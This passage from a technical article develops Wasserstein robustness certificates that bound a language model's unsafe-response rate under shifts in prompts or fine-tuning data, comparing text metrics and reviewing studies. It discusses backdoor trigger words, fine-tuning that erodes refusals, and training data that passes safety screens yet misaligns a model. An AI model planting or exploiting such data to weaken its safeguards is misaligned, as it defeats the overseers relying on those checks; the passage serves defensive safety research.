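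The dual problem confirms both numbers. At $\lambda=2$, the average of the last column is $0.01\times1+0.05\times0.8=0.05$, so the unsafe rate can be at most $0.05+2\varepsilon$, which is 9% for a radius of 0.02 and 25% for 0.1. Because there are plans that reach these rates, they are the exact worst cases. Other values of $\lambda$ give valid but looser limits. At a radius of 0.02, $\lambda=1$ gives 54.5% and $\lambda=10$ gives 21%.

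The limit rises fastest at small radii. Up to a radius of 0.005, the adversary moves the near group, and each extra 0.001 adds one percentage point. Beyond that, each 0.001 adds only 0.2 points, until the limit reaches 100% at 0.475. A few borderline prompts can therefore account for most of the increase at a small radius.

At a radius of 0.02, the adversary moves only a fraction of the far group. Blanchet and Murthy use a random rule that moves each prompt at the threshold distance with the same probability, here $0.015/0.47$, or about 3.2%. Gao and Kleywegt show that splitting one prompt is enough. Whenever a worst-case distribution exists for $N$ test prompts, there is one on at most $N+1$ points. For the company's 330 prompts, the computation would only require sorting the distances and keeping a running total.

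The worst-case unsafe rate depends considerably on the order of the Wasserstein distance. $W_2$ limits the total squared distance moved, weighted by mass, to the squared radius. At a radius of 0.1 the limit is 0.01, and moving one unit of mass from the far group adds 0.25 to the total. $W_\infty$ lets every prompt move by up to the radius, regardless of how far the others move.

| Radius | Worst case for $W_1$ | Worst case for $W_2$ | Worst case for $W_\infty$ |
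|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 25% | 9.8% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The calculation is easy only because the example supplies the distances. For a real model, nobody knows $d(x,A)$, and the two ways of estimating it err in opposite directions. If a red team finds an unsafe rewording of a prompt at a distance of 0.3, the true distance is at most 0.3, so using such findings in the calculation gives a lower bound on the worst-case unsafe rate. A certificate needs an upper bound, which requires a proof that no unsafe prompt lies closer than some distance. A failed search can't replace this proof because it may have missed a closer unsafe prompt, which would make the computed bound too low.

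### When the limit jumps to 100%

If the other 99% of prompts in the example each had an unsafe neighbour at a distance of 0.001, the limit at a radius of 0.001 would be 100%, because moving them all would use 0.00099 of the allowed 0.001. Zhang and colleagues give the extreme case, in which all the reference mass sits at the point 0 on a line and every other point counts as unsafe. The worst-case rate is then 0% at radius zero and 100% at every positive radius. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use almost the same example to show that a worst-case limit need not approach the true expected loss as the radius shrinks.

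A better proof cannot lower such a limit, because some distribution in the ball reaches it. Lowering it requires changing the ground metric, the way answers are scored, or the model itself.

Adding three "magic words" to prompts raised the unsafe rate of Qi and colleagues' model from 4.2% to 63.3%, so at least 59.1% of the prompts went from a safe response to an unsafe one. Suppose the chosen metric puts each prompt at a distance of 0.05 from its version with the words added. Moving 59.1% of the probability mass from those prompts to their altered versions then shifts the distribution by just under 0.03 in $W_1$ and raises the unsafe rate to 63.3%. Any valid $W_1$ certificate for that model with a radius of 0.03 must therefore have a limit of at least 63.3%. A model without a planted trigger may have fewer unsafe neighbours so close by, but the certificate's author would have to prove that.

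Zhang and colleagues also state that the jump cannot occur if the unsafe probability rises by at most $\psi(d)$ over a distance $d$, for some continuous, concave function $\psi$ with $\psi(0)=0$. The worst-case rate over a $W_1$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ is then at most the rate at the reference distribution plus $\psi(\varepsilon)$. Finding a suitable $\psi$ for a neural network is one way to get a usable bound without searching through prompts.

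### Bounding the slope

The simplest choice of $\psi$ is linear, $\psi(d)=Ld$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of $f$. It gives the familiar upper bound, the reference rate plus $L\varepsilon$. Setting the multiplier to $\lambda=L$ in the dual problem for $W_1$ gives the same bound, because $f(z)-L\,d(x,z)$ never exceeds $f(x)$ and so its supremum over $z$ is $f(x)$. The bound also holds for $W_p$ with $p>1$, since $W_1$ is never larger than $W_p$.

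The Lipschitz bound can be loose because it multiplies the radius by the steepest slope of $f$ anywhere, even if few prompts lie where $f$ is that steep. In the first example, suppose the smallest distance between a safe and an unsafe prompt is 0.1. Since $f$ jumps from 0 to 1 over that gap, $L=1/0.1=10$. At a radius of 0.02, the Lipschitz bound is $1\%+10\times0.02=21\%$, while the true worst case is 9%. At a radius of 0.1, the bound is 101%, which is vacuous, while the true worst case is 25%.

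Improving much on this bound requires knowing more about $f$ than its steepest slope, $L$. By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, which Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn cite, $W_1$ is the largest amount by which the average of a function with slope at most 1 can differ between two distributions. So for every shift, there is a function with slope at most $L$ whose average changes by essentially $L$ times the distance. $L$ also becomes extremely large for deep networks, as Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2022) point out in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*.

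### Charging for squared distance

Sinha and colleagues do carry out the inner search, but only at prices that make it easy. They fix the price, which they write as $\gamma$, charge for squared distance as $W_2$ does, and compute for each example

$$s_\gamma(x)=\sup_z\big\{f(z)-\gamma\,\|z-x\|^2\big\}.$$

In general, finding the worst case means maximizing a function with many local maxima. Sinha and colleagues prove that this is NP-hard for networks with ReLU activations, whose graph has a kink at zero, so no polynomial-time method is known. They therefore require the loss to be smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $L_{zz}$ per unit of distance. If $\gamma$ is larger than $L_{zz}$, the penalty curves downwards more strongly than the loss can curve upwards, so the penalized loss has a single maximum, which ordinary gradient ascent finds.

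For a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ in $W_2$, the upper bound on the worst case is $\gamma\varepsilon^2$ plus the average of $s_\gamma$ over the test examples. The bound is valid at any radius, but for a given $\gamma$ it equals the worst case on the sample at only one. The user chooses $\gamma$ first and learns this radius after gradient ascent has moved each example from $x$ to its peak. The square of the radius is the average squared distance of these moves.

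A large $\gamma$ suits small radii. Suppose the unsafe probability rises along a logistic curve from 10% to 90% over a distance of 0.044. The curve's steepest slope is 25, and $L_{zz}$ is about 960. If $\gamma$ is also 960, the term $\gamma\varepsilon^2$ alone adds about 10 percentage points to the limit at a radius of 0.01 and about 100 at 0.032. A smaller $\gamma$ would give a lower limit at the larger radius, but gradient ascent could then stop at the wrong peak and return a value of $s_\gamma$ that is too small. Sinha and colleagues therefore claim guarantees only for small to moderate amounts of robustness, and say that beyond these their method becomes a heuristic, like competing methods.

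They also use the method for training. Each step moves an example towards its peak and then updates the weights on the moved example, which takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training. In 2017 they used it to train a convolutional network with smooth activations on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Their network and four others, one trained normally and three with other defences, classified at least 99% of the test images correctly. Under attacks too slight for people to notice, their network matched or outperformed the three with other defences, but it did worse under large attacks. On a second, synthetic data set of points in a plane, the certificate was almost tight near the radius reached in training.

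At the penalty used for MNIST, the search had a single peak for 98% of the training images, so gradient ascent was not guaranteed to find the worst case for the other 2%. The plotted certificates also left out the term for sampling error. That term grows with the number of weights, and Sinha and colleagues concede that it may be too large for security-critical uses.

The sampling error can be smaller for a finished model. The paper's term is large because its guarantee holds for all possible weights at once. If we fix the weights and the penalty $\gamma$ before drawing the prompts, the values $s_\gamma(x_i)$ are independent numbers between 0 and 1, so the Hoeffding correction of 6.7 points for 330 prompts applies unchanged. In the first example, where $\gamma$ was 2, it would raise an estimated limit of 9% to 15.7%.

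Gradient ascent is also hard to apply to text, because it needs a continuous space and prompts are discrete. One could run it on the vectors that a language model receives in place of words. Most points in that space correspond to no text, so the search would include impossible prompts, and the limit would be valid but higher than necessary. The method would also require a proven value of $L_{zz}$ for the whole model, because checking curvature at the test prompts does not establish it at the points between them.

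### Adding noise to the input

Kumar and colleagues make the model less sensitive by randomizing its inputs, which requires no knowledge of the network. Their system replaces each input $x$ with a random variant drawn from a distribution $S(x)$ before passing it to the model. For example, the variant can be $x$ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate. Let $\bar f(x)$ be the average of $f$ over these variants. The proof has three steps.

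- Two nearby inputs produce overlapping clouds of variants. Since $f$ lies between 0 and 1, $\bar f(x)$ and $\bar f(y)$ differ by at most the total variation between $S(x)$ and $S(y)$.
- Choose a concave, increasing function $\psi$ such that this total variation is at most $\psi(d(x,y))$.
- Average over the best transport plan. For a concave function, the average of the values is at most the value at the average (Jensen's inequality), so the unsafe rate changes by at most $\psi(\varepsilon)$ anywhere in a $W_1$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$.

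For Gaussian noise and straight-line distance,

$$\psi(\varepsilon)=\operatorname{erf}\!\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma}\Big),$$

where erf is the error function, a standard function related to the normal distribution. Only the ratio of the radius to the noise matters.

| Radius | Points added, $\sigma=0.1$ | Points added, $\sigma=0.5$ | Points added, $\sigma=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 8.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
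| 0.1 | 38.3 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 98.8 | 38.3 | 19.7 |

Noise with $\sigma=0.5$ reduces the Lipschitz constant to about 0.8, regardless of the original network. Like Weber and colleagues' Hellinger certificate, the method treats the model as a black box.

The certificate applies to the randomised model and gives no limit for the original. To benefit from it, the company would have to deploy its support bot with the noise switched on and add $\psi(\varepsilon)$ to the unsafe rate measured with noise. The certificate limits only the average over prompts and noise, so a particular prompt may still get an unsafe answer every time. The method takes little compute because it needs only one random variant per input, both in use and when measuring the average.

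In experiments from 2022, Kumar and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and certified a lower limit on accuracy, which is equivalent to an upper limit on the error rate. In most of the experiments, they measured the distance between two images by how much one must adjust a property such as hue or brightness to change one image into the other. If no adjustment does so, the distance is infinite.

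For hue, they rotated the colours of each image by a random angle drawn uniformly from the full circle. An image and its recoloured version then produce the same distribution of variants, so $\psi$ is zero, and the certified accuracy was 87.9% at every finite radius. A similar method for colour balance, which keeps one randomly chosen colour channel and blanks the others, gave 87.1%. These guarantees are strong, but they cover narrow shifts, since the hue ball contains only recoloured versions of the original photographs.

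For brightness and saturation, they drew both dial settings uniformly between 0 and $a$, which gives $\psi(\varepsilon)=\varepsilon/a$ up to a maximum of 1. In one comparison $a$ was 12, so each unit of distance lowered the certified accuracy by 8.3 points. Across the three kinds of shift, the certified accuracy was often higher than the accuracy an ordinary model achieved on randomly shifted images. Certifying a whole distribution from 100,000 samples at 99.9% confidence took about 25 seconds on one graphics card.

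They also tested distance in pixel space, with an attacker that used its budget as in the example above, altering the images that needed the smallest changes and leaving the rest alone. Under this attack, the undefended model's accuracy fell far below the randomised model's certified accuracy.

A last experiment makes a prompt claim, though its use of altered training data can make it look like a data claim. Some people alter the images they publish so that models trained on them learn nothing useful. Kumar and colleagues trained a randomised classifier on 20,000 such images and certified a minimum accuracy on clean images. To do this, they measured the finished classifier's accuracy on 10,000 other altered images, held back from training, and then bounded how much its accuracy could differ between altered and clean images. The proof compares two input distributions for one fixed model, so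 they could not have used it to predict the accuracy before training.

### What noise would do to a prompt

The theorem needs only a random rule for changing inputs and a concave bound on the total variation, so it is not limited to images. For text, one could add Gaussian noise to an embedding that the model takes as its input, but the total noise grows with the number of coordinates. With $\sigma=0.5$ and 1,000 coordinates, the noise moves a point by about $0.5\times\sqrt{1000}\approx16$, which is about 160 times the radius of 0.1 at which the certificate adds 8 points. If the embeddings have length 1, as many do, little of the prompt's information would remain.

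Masking words is an alternative that works on the text itself. Let the distance between two prompts of equal length be the number of positions where their words differ, and let the system hide each word independently with probability $q$. If two prompts differ in $k$ words, their masked versions look alike only when the mask hides all $k$, which happens with probability $q^k$. The total variation is therefore $1-q^k$, which is concave in $k$, and the theorem gives

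$$\text{unsafe rate anywhere in the ball}\ \le\ \text{unsafe rate of the masked model}+1-q^{\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now the average number of changed words per prompt. To cover an average of one changed word at a cost of 10 points, the system has to hide 90% of the words. Hiding half of them costs 50 points.

A low limit on the unsafe rate would be easy to misread here, because the measured rate may fall simply because masking hides most of the request. A model that sees one word in ten of a harmful request can rarely give useful help with it. In the image experiments, noise that destroyed the picture would have lowered the certified accuracy, so the score penalised too much noise. The unsafe rate doesn't penalise too much masking, so the company would also have to test the masked bot on ordinary customer questions, and the bot would probably fail that test.

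## Choosing how the distance between texts is measured

The certificate for masked prompts counted changed words, and the examples before it used invented distances. To certify a real model, the company has to choose a ground metric for text. The theorems hold for almost any metric, so a certificate based on a poor one is still true, but it is useless because either the constants $L$ and $K$ are so large that the limit is vacuous, or next quarter's dialogues are so far from the old ones that they fall outside the ball.

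Two requests can use nearly the same words even though only one is harmful. "How can I kill a Python process?" asks how to stop a computer program, while "How can I kill a person?" asks for help with murder. Language models mix up such requests. In an example from *Think Before Refusal* (2025), a model with standard instruction fine-tuning refused the Python question as "illegal or harmful".

Three questions help to judge a metric:

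- Do texts that lie close together get similar safety treatment? If not, $L$ is large.
- Do fine-tuning sets that lie close together do similar damage to safety? If not, $K$ is large.
- Does every point in the space correspond to a real text? If not, the ball contains distributions that can never occur, and the limit is higher than it needs to be.

Models treat harmful requests very differently from harmless ones that sound similar. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on two collections of harmful requests and two of harmless questions that sound harmful. When the safety examples contained only a refusal, the model complied with 6% and 1% of the harmful requests and with 58% and 65% of the harmless questions. When they contained only the reason for refusing, it complied with 6% of the harmful requests in both collections and with 81% and 84% of the harmless questions. Helping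 with a harmless question is not unsafe, so a model that refuses every harmful request has an unsafe rate of zero on both kinds of request. The metric has to separate the two kinds once the model starts to comply with harmful requests, as it often does after fine-tuning.

For the data claim, the metric also has to compare answers. Instructions for killing a person and a refusal to provide them are about the same subject, but the instructions teach the model to comply and the refusal teaches it to refuse.

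### Counting edits

The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-word insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one into the other. A small distance means nearly identical wording. Deleting "Python" and changing "process" to "person" turns the harmless request above into the harmful one, so they are two edits apart. "What command stops a running Python script?" means much the same as the harmless request but is six edits away from it.

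Edit distance suits shifts such as typing errors or a few added trigger words. It works poorly for the company's dialogues, because two customers can describe the same problem in entirely different words. Any ball wide enough to hold next quarter's data would also hold data sets in which a few changed words make every example harmful. But every point in this space is at least a text that somebody could type, even if most are gibberish.

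### Embeddings from a frozen encoder

A sentence encoder is a neural network trained to give texts of similar meaning similar embeddings. Texts whose embeddings are close together usually share a subject. A good encoder would probably place the two Python questions closer to each other than to the question about murder. But its embeddings may not reflect the difference between complying and refusing, or between a list and a paragraph, if nothing in its training required it to distinguish them.

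The usual choices are the straight-line (Euclidean) distance and the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. If one first scales every embedding to length 1, the two are closely related:

$$\|u-v\|^2 = 2\,(1-\cos(u,v)).$$

A cosine distance of 0.02 therefore corresponds to a straight-line distance of 0.2. The smallest average cosine distance between two data sets is half the square of their $W_2$ distance.

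Cosine distances between successive versions of a dataset cannot be added up to bound the total shift. Three embeddings at angles of 0, 45 and 90 degrees have cosine distances of 0.29 between neighbours but 1 between the outer two. If the company's data moved by 0.29 each quarter, the company could not conclude that the data had moved by at most 0.58 over two quarters. It could if it used straight-line distance, which obeys the triangle inequality, so the total shift is never more than the sum of the quarterly shifts.

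Straight-line distance depends on the scale of the embeddings. If the company multiplied every embedding by 10, the same ball would have a radius of 1 instead of 0.1, $L$ would fall to a tenth of its value, and the product $L\varepsilon$ would stay the same. So a radius is meaningless unless the certificate also specifies the encoder and the scaling. The radius needed also depends on the number of coordinates.

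Scaling each embedding to length 1 removes this ambiguity but caps the distance between any two texts at 2. Replacing 1% of a data set with any other texts then moves it by at most 0.02 in $W_1$. For the company, a ball of radius 0.02 would include data sets with 50 fully harmful examples among the 5,000 dialogues, so the certificate would have to cover them. Qi and colleagues needed only ten harmful examples to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, but those ten were the entire training set, so 50 among thousands of harmless ones might have less effect.

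Sentence embeddings also fail the third test, because most points in their space don't correspond to any text. Restricting the worst-case search to a list of real texts avoids this, but the resulting limit covers only distributions over that list.

### The model's own hidden states

The company could instead use the language model's own activations, usually called hidden states, as embeddings. A small distance then means that the model represents two texts similarly. This is attractive for safety because Cao and colleagues found that a simple probe could still separate harmful from harmless requests in the hidden states of all 138 of their fine-tuned models. But their probe used one learned direction, while the ordinary distance adds up differences in all directions, most of which may have nothing to do with harm.

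Researchers also have to choose a model, a layer and a token, and published choices differ. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) used the final hidden state at the last token of the answer, from a model without safety training. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used a middle layer at the last token of the prompt, so the answer is not included.

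The company must measure distance with one frozen copy of a model and identify that copy in the certificate, because hidden states move during fine-tuning. *Accidental Vulnerability* (Pandey, Simko and colleagues, 2025) tracked this movement every 50 training steps, using the cosine distance between a model's current hidden states and those from 50 steps earlier. The drift was larger early in training than later. If the company embedded last quarter's data with the old model and this quarter's with the new one, the measured distance would mix the change in the data with the change in the model. The new model also does not exist yet when the company needs the distance.

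### Learned metrics and forbidden moves

A metric can give some directions in the embedding space more weight than others. One common form is

$$d_M(u,v)=\sqrt{(u-v)^{\top}M\,(u-v)},$$

where $M$ is a table of weights learned from data. With suitable weights, the distance ignores everything except the position along a single direction. *DataShield* (2026) uses such a direction to rank harmless-looking training examples. Its method takes a "compliance direction" from the contrast between compliant answers and refusals, and scores each example by how far it shifts the model's representation that way. In most of the settings tested, the examples it ranked highest damaged safety more than those chosen by competing methods.

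A distance built on the direction that *DataShield* uses to rank single examples would be small whenever two examples push the model towards compliance by the same amount, so it would miss damage in any other direction. Li and colleagues give a reason to expect such damage. They fine-tuned Olmo-3.1-32B on several narrow harmful data sets and extracted the direction in its hidden states associated with misaligned answers. The average cosine similarity was 0.77 between the directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice, but −0.04 between those from bad medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned.

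Another option is to forbid certain changes by assigning them an infinite distance. Sinha and colleagues did this for classification, letting the adversary alter an image but not its label. For fine-tuning data, the label could record whether an example is harmful, or whether the answer is a refusal. Two datasets with a small distance between them then have exactly the same share of every label, and are close within each label.

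An infinite penalty for changing a label is very strict. If last quarter's dialogues contained 40 refusals and this quarter's contain 41, the distance between the two sets is infinite. A large but finite penalty is more practical. With a penalty of 10 per changed label, the extra refusal adds about 0.002 to the distance.

Forbidding moves is only as reliable as the labels it depends on. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a model.

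Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, found the same weakness in ordinary data. They had a judge model score the 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning collection, and dropped the 20% it rated worst. Jailbreak attacks succeeded 47.3% of the time against a small Qwen model trained on the rest, compared with 47.7% when it was trained on the full collection. Using that judge's labels in the distance would therefore have ruled out few of the moves that make a model less safe.

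### Whether close data sets do similar damage

To support the data claim, a metric must not place a damaging data set close to a harmless one. Writing $g(D)$ for the unsafe rate after training on $D$, each data set near the reference $D_0$ gives a lower bound on the constant:

$$K\ \ge\ \frac{g(D)-g(D_0)}{W(D,D_0)}.$$

Even one pair of close data sets with very different results makes $K$ large. The opposite error, placing two equally harmless sets far apart, only makes the certificate more conservative. Results from Pandey and colleagues suggest that this error is common. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B separately on Alpaca and on questions about electrical engineering, law and cybersecurity. Average attack success rose from 18.8% to between 20.0% and 21.7% for all four, though a topic-based encoder would place the sets far apart.

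A distance between data sets also cannot account for differences between starting models. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of a Llama 3 model with different safety training on 100 Alpaca examples. Their unsafe rates afterwards were 59.6%, 75.4% and 85.7%.

The study by Hsiung and colleagues is the most direct test of similarity, but it varied the safety data instead of the fine-tuning data. They gave Llama-2 base models their own safety training, using 1,000 or 5,000 refusals and other safe answers to harmful prompts. They selected these either at random or because their hidden states had the highest or lowest cosine similarity to a particular fine-tuning task. Next they fine-tuned the models on that task and measured the share of unsafe answers. Here are the results with 5,000 safety examples and no extra defences:

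| Model and fine-tuning data | Safety data most similar to the task | Random safety data | Least similar safety data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before fine-tuning | 7.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 7B, Alpaca | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| 7B, SAMSum (dialogue summaries) | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| 7B, 100 harmful examples | 67.0% | 66.7% | 69.7% |
| 13B, before fine-tuning | 16.7% | 11.3% | 10.3% |
| 13B, Alpaca | 52.8% | 53.3% | 48.7% |
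| 13B, SAMSum | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% |
| 13B, 100 harmful examples | 80.7% | 78.3% | 76.3% |

Similar safety data usually left the model less safe. The headline gap of 10.33 points comes from the 13B model on SAMSum, but the models with similar safety data were already 6.3 points worse on average before fine-tuning, which leaves a gap of about 4 points. The 7B models started almost equal, and their gaps were 5.0 and 3.3 points on harmless data, and 3.0 and 7.3 points with 1,000 safety examples. Each gap alone is weak evidence, because Hsiung and colleagues report one figure per setting, and changing the random seed moved Cao and colleagues' results by a median of 5 points. The direction was fairly consistent, but the last 7B row shows the reverse, and with 1,000 safety examples, randomly chosen safety data did worse than similar data on Alpaca, at 56.3% against 48.3%.

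A company has to centre its ball on a fine-tuning set that it has already trained on and tested. Hsiung and colleagues found more damage when the fine-tuning data resembled the model's safety-training data. If the effect is real, the safety-training data would be a poor centre, because data near safe examples is not necessarily safe.

How uniform the fine-tuning data are may also matter, and this can differ greatly between two data sets that are equally far from the reference. Hsiung and colleagues sorted Alpaca into 20 clusters by hidden state and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples from a cluster of list-style questions. This did more damage than 100 examples that an earlier method had chosen for their similarity to harmful data. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) reports that categories of harmful data with more uniform examples tended to misalign models more. The average cosine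 similarity within a category was 0.795 for malware and 0.636 for legal opinions.

### Using transport distances to filter data

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment*, used distances between whole data sets to improve safety. Their method, Safety Optimal Transport, gives each fine-tuning example a weight. It chooses the weights $w$ to pull the weighted data $P_w$ towards a safe set $Q$ and push it away from a harmful set $M$:

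$$\min_w\ (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{OT}(P_w,Q)-\lambda\,\mathrm{OT}(P_w,M).$$

Here OT is the smallest average distance needed to move one data set onto the other, and $\lambda$, set to 0.5, balances the two aims. The distance between two examples is the cosine distance between their hidden states. These come from a frozen copy of the aligned model, at the last layer and the last token of the combined question and answer. To speed up the computation, the method adds a term that favours spread-out transport plans.

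In the main experiments, the fine-tuning sets had 5,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. The safe set contained 50 examples from the same task, and the harmful set contained 5,000 from a public collection. The method kept the 4,000 examples with the highest weights. On SlimOrca, a general instruction set, it lowered the harmfulness score from 0.426 to 0.197 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.649 to 0.166 for Qwen3-8B. On the maths set MetaMathQA, it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 0.371 to 0.033.

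Distances between hidden states can help find harmful examples mixed into ordinary data. That is easier than predicting the damage from entirely harmless data. DSIR, an older method that compares word statistics, did nearly as well as Safety Optimal Transport in some settings. For Llama-3.1-8B on the maths dataset GSM8K, DSIR scored 0.076 and Safety Optimal Transport scored 0.074.

When Wang, Li and colleagues used general safety data as the safe set instead of the 50 task examples, the score on SlimOrca rose to 0.543, which is worse than with no filtering. Using a different harmful set made almost no difference (0.194). Closeness to general safety data therefore gave no protection in this experiment, which agrees with Hsiung and colleagues' results. Wang, Li and colleagues did not derive a limit on the unsafe rate from their distances.

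### Comparing the effects of training examples

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, compared several ways of ranking harmless examples by risk. Their own method, SQSD, ignores what a text looks like and asks how training on it would change the weights. They first trained one copy of the model on safety data and another on harmful data, which gives a safety direction $V^{\text{safe}}$ and a danger direction $V^{\text{danger}}$ in the space of weights. For each example $z$, they computed the change $\Delta W_m(z)$ that one training step would make to each part $m$ of the model. The risk score is

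$$\sum_m\Big\langle \frac{\Delta W_m(z)}{\|\Delta W_m(z)\|},\ \hat V_m^{\text{danger}}-\hat V_m^{\text{safe}}\Big\rangle,$$

where the hats mean that each direction has length 1 and the brackets stand for the inner product. A high score means that the step points towards danger more than towards safety.

To test a ranking, they drew five samples of 1,000 examples from its top to its bottom and fine-tuned a separate model on each. With a good ranking, the unsafe rate should fall steadily from the first sample to the last. For Qwen3-8B and Dolly, the unsafe rates were:

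| Ranking method | Highest risk | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-Anchor (similarity of hidden states to harmful and safe examples) | 10% | 16% | 52% | 28% | 26% |
| LARF (similarity of hidden states at safety-sensitive layers) | 84% | 71% | 13% | 19% | 1% |
| Reward model that scores the text's safety | 60% | 15% | 5% | 14% | 5% |
| SQSD with the BeaverTails danger direction | 71% | 29% | 10% | 7% | 3% |

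Across three models and two data sets, neither ranking based on hidden states produced rates that fell steadily from the highest-risk sample to the lowest in any of the six cases. SQSD, tested with two versions of its danger direction, did so in 10 of 12. Hidden states were still of some use, since LARF separated the extremes better than SQSD for Qwen3-8B on Dolly. On Alpaca, LARF's gap for the same model was 12 points, against 48 for SQSD with the BeaverTails direction. For Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, LARF's highest- and lowest-risk samples gave rates of 1.3% and 1.6%, while the middle one gave 15.8%.

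The results of Reddy and colleagues also favour measuring distance by training effects rather than surface content. They compared 6,000 examples of insecure code with 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code. Training on the insecure set can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They scored each example by how closely its gradient, the direction of the weight change it would cause, matched the gradients of such harmful answers. An insecure example outscored a secure one 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model and 86.5% for a Mistral model, where chance would give 50%. They computed these gradients in models that had already become misaligned, so the result does not show that gradients from the original model could have predicted the damage.

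Their filter does not have this limitation. It used a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters to remove the 20% of Tulu 3 whose gradients best matched those of unsafe answers. Attack success on the larger Qwen model fell from 47.7% to 37%, compared with 47.3% using the judge's filter.

One could turn gradients into a ground metric by treating each example's normalised weight change as its embedding. A small distance would then mean that two examples push the model in similar directions at the start of training. The metric would miss how those directions change later in training, and the frozen copy of the model used to compute the gradients would have to be chosen carefully. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues computed their scores from a model state that responded weakly to the danger direction, the unsafe rate for the highest-risk sample on Dolly fell from 71% to 38%. But the scores did transfer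 between models. A ranking computed with Llama-3.1-8B still ordered the samples correctly for Qwen3-8B, with unsafe rates falling from 42.6% to 1.6%.

### Similar tasks, different harm

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, object that overlap between data sets cannot fully explain why tasks that look alike differ so much in their effect on safety. They trace the damage to the curvature of the training loss. An earlier experiment by He and colleagues, which Reddy and colleagues describe, supports the objection. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples chosen by their gradients raised attack success above 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples from the same data. The chosen examples were disproportionately lists, bullet points and maths questions.

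The strongest evidence for using distance comes from predicting which prompts a harmful fine-tuning run will affect, which is a slightly different question. Li and colleagues took 822 prompts from a public chat service and measured the cosine distance from each prompt's hidden state to the average hidden state of the training prompts. They then fine-tuned six models on narrow harmful data sets, in 12 combinations of model and data set, and gave them the 822 prompts. Prompts closer to the training data got more harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models. Averaging over groups of up to 20 prompts and reporting the best layer probably strengthened the correlation, though it appeared across many layers.

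When Li and colleagues paraphrased the prompts or added random words, the same distance no longer predicted how the harmfulness of the answers would change. This is a serious weakness for a certificate with a small radius, which has to be accurate for small changes. Changing only the format, by rewriting advice as code or code as advice, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%.

None of these groups compared the Wasserstein distance between pairs of fine-tuning sets with the difference in the damage they did. The company could make variants of last quarter's data at several distances from the original, including some chosen to do as much damage as possible, and train a model on each. The largest ratio of added unsafe answers to distance would be a lower bound on $K$. If He and colleagues' two sets of 100 examples were 0.2 apart in some metric, the gap of at least 57 points would make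 $K$ at least 2.85. A radius of 0.1 would then add at least 28.5 points to the certified limit.

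## Choosing the radius

Once the company has chosen a ground metric, it has to choose a radius, which sets how far from the reference the certificate covers. A larger radius raises the limit, but if the radius is too small, the ball may leave out the distribution the model actually encounters, and the limit then does not apply to that distribution.

Two different gaps use up the radius. The company tested its model on a sample of 330 prompts, $\hat P$, which differs by chance from the larger pool $P$. The prompts that users send later may also come from a different distribution, $Q$. By the triangle inequality,

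$$W(\hat P,Q)\ \le\ W(\hat P,P)+W(P,Q),$$

so a ball around the sample contains $Q$ if its radius is at least the sum of a sampling part and a shift part. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, build a bound in this way for one-dimensional scores and $W_\infty$. They give a formula for the sampling part, but the user has to supply the shift part, and they list estimating it from data as an open problem.

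Much of the theory of Wasserstein DRO sets the radius according to how far a finite sample can lie from its source, and assumes that future data come from that same source. A radius chosen this way accounts for sampling error but not for a real shift in the data.

### The curse of dimensionality

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn take the sampling part from a theorem that Nicolas Fournier and Arnaud Guillin published in 2015. It requires that very distant points be very rare, which is automatic if every embedding has length 1. For $N$ independent samples in $d$ dimensions (other than $d=2$, which needs a slightly different formula) and any $\varepsilon\le1$,

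$$\Pr\{W_1(P,\hat P_N)\ge\varepsilon\}\ \le\ c_1\exp\!\big(-c_2N\varepsilon^{\max(d,2)}\big),$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the dimension and on how quickly the distribution thins out. Setting the right-hand side equal to an acceptable probability of failure $\beta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the radius

$$\varepsilon_N(\beta)=\Big(\frac{\ln(c_1/\beta)}{c_2N}\Big)^{1/\max(d,2)}.$$

Above two dimensions, the radius therefore shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/d}$, which is slower for larger $d$ (the curse of dimensionality). With a million examples, this factor is 0.25 for $d=10$ and 0.98 for $d=768$, a common length for text embeddings. With 5,000 examples and $d=768$ it is 0.99, so collecting 200 times as much data would shrink the radius by less than 1%. Halving the radius takes $2^d$ times as many examples, about a thousand times as many for $d=10$ and more than $10^{231}$ times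 for $d=768$.

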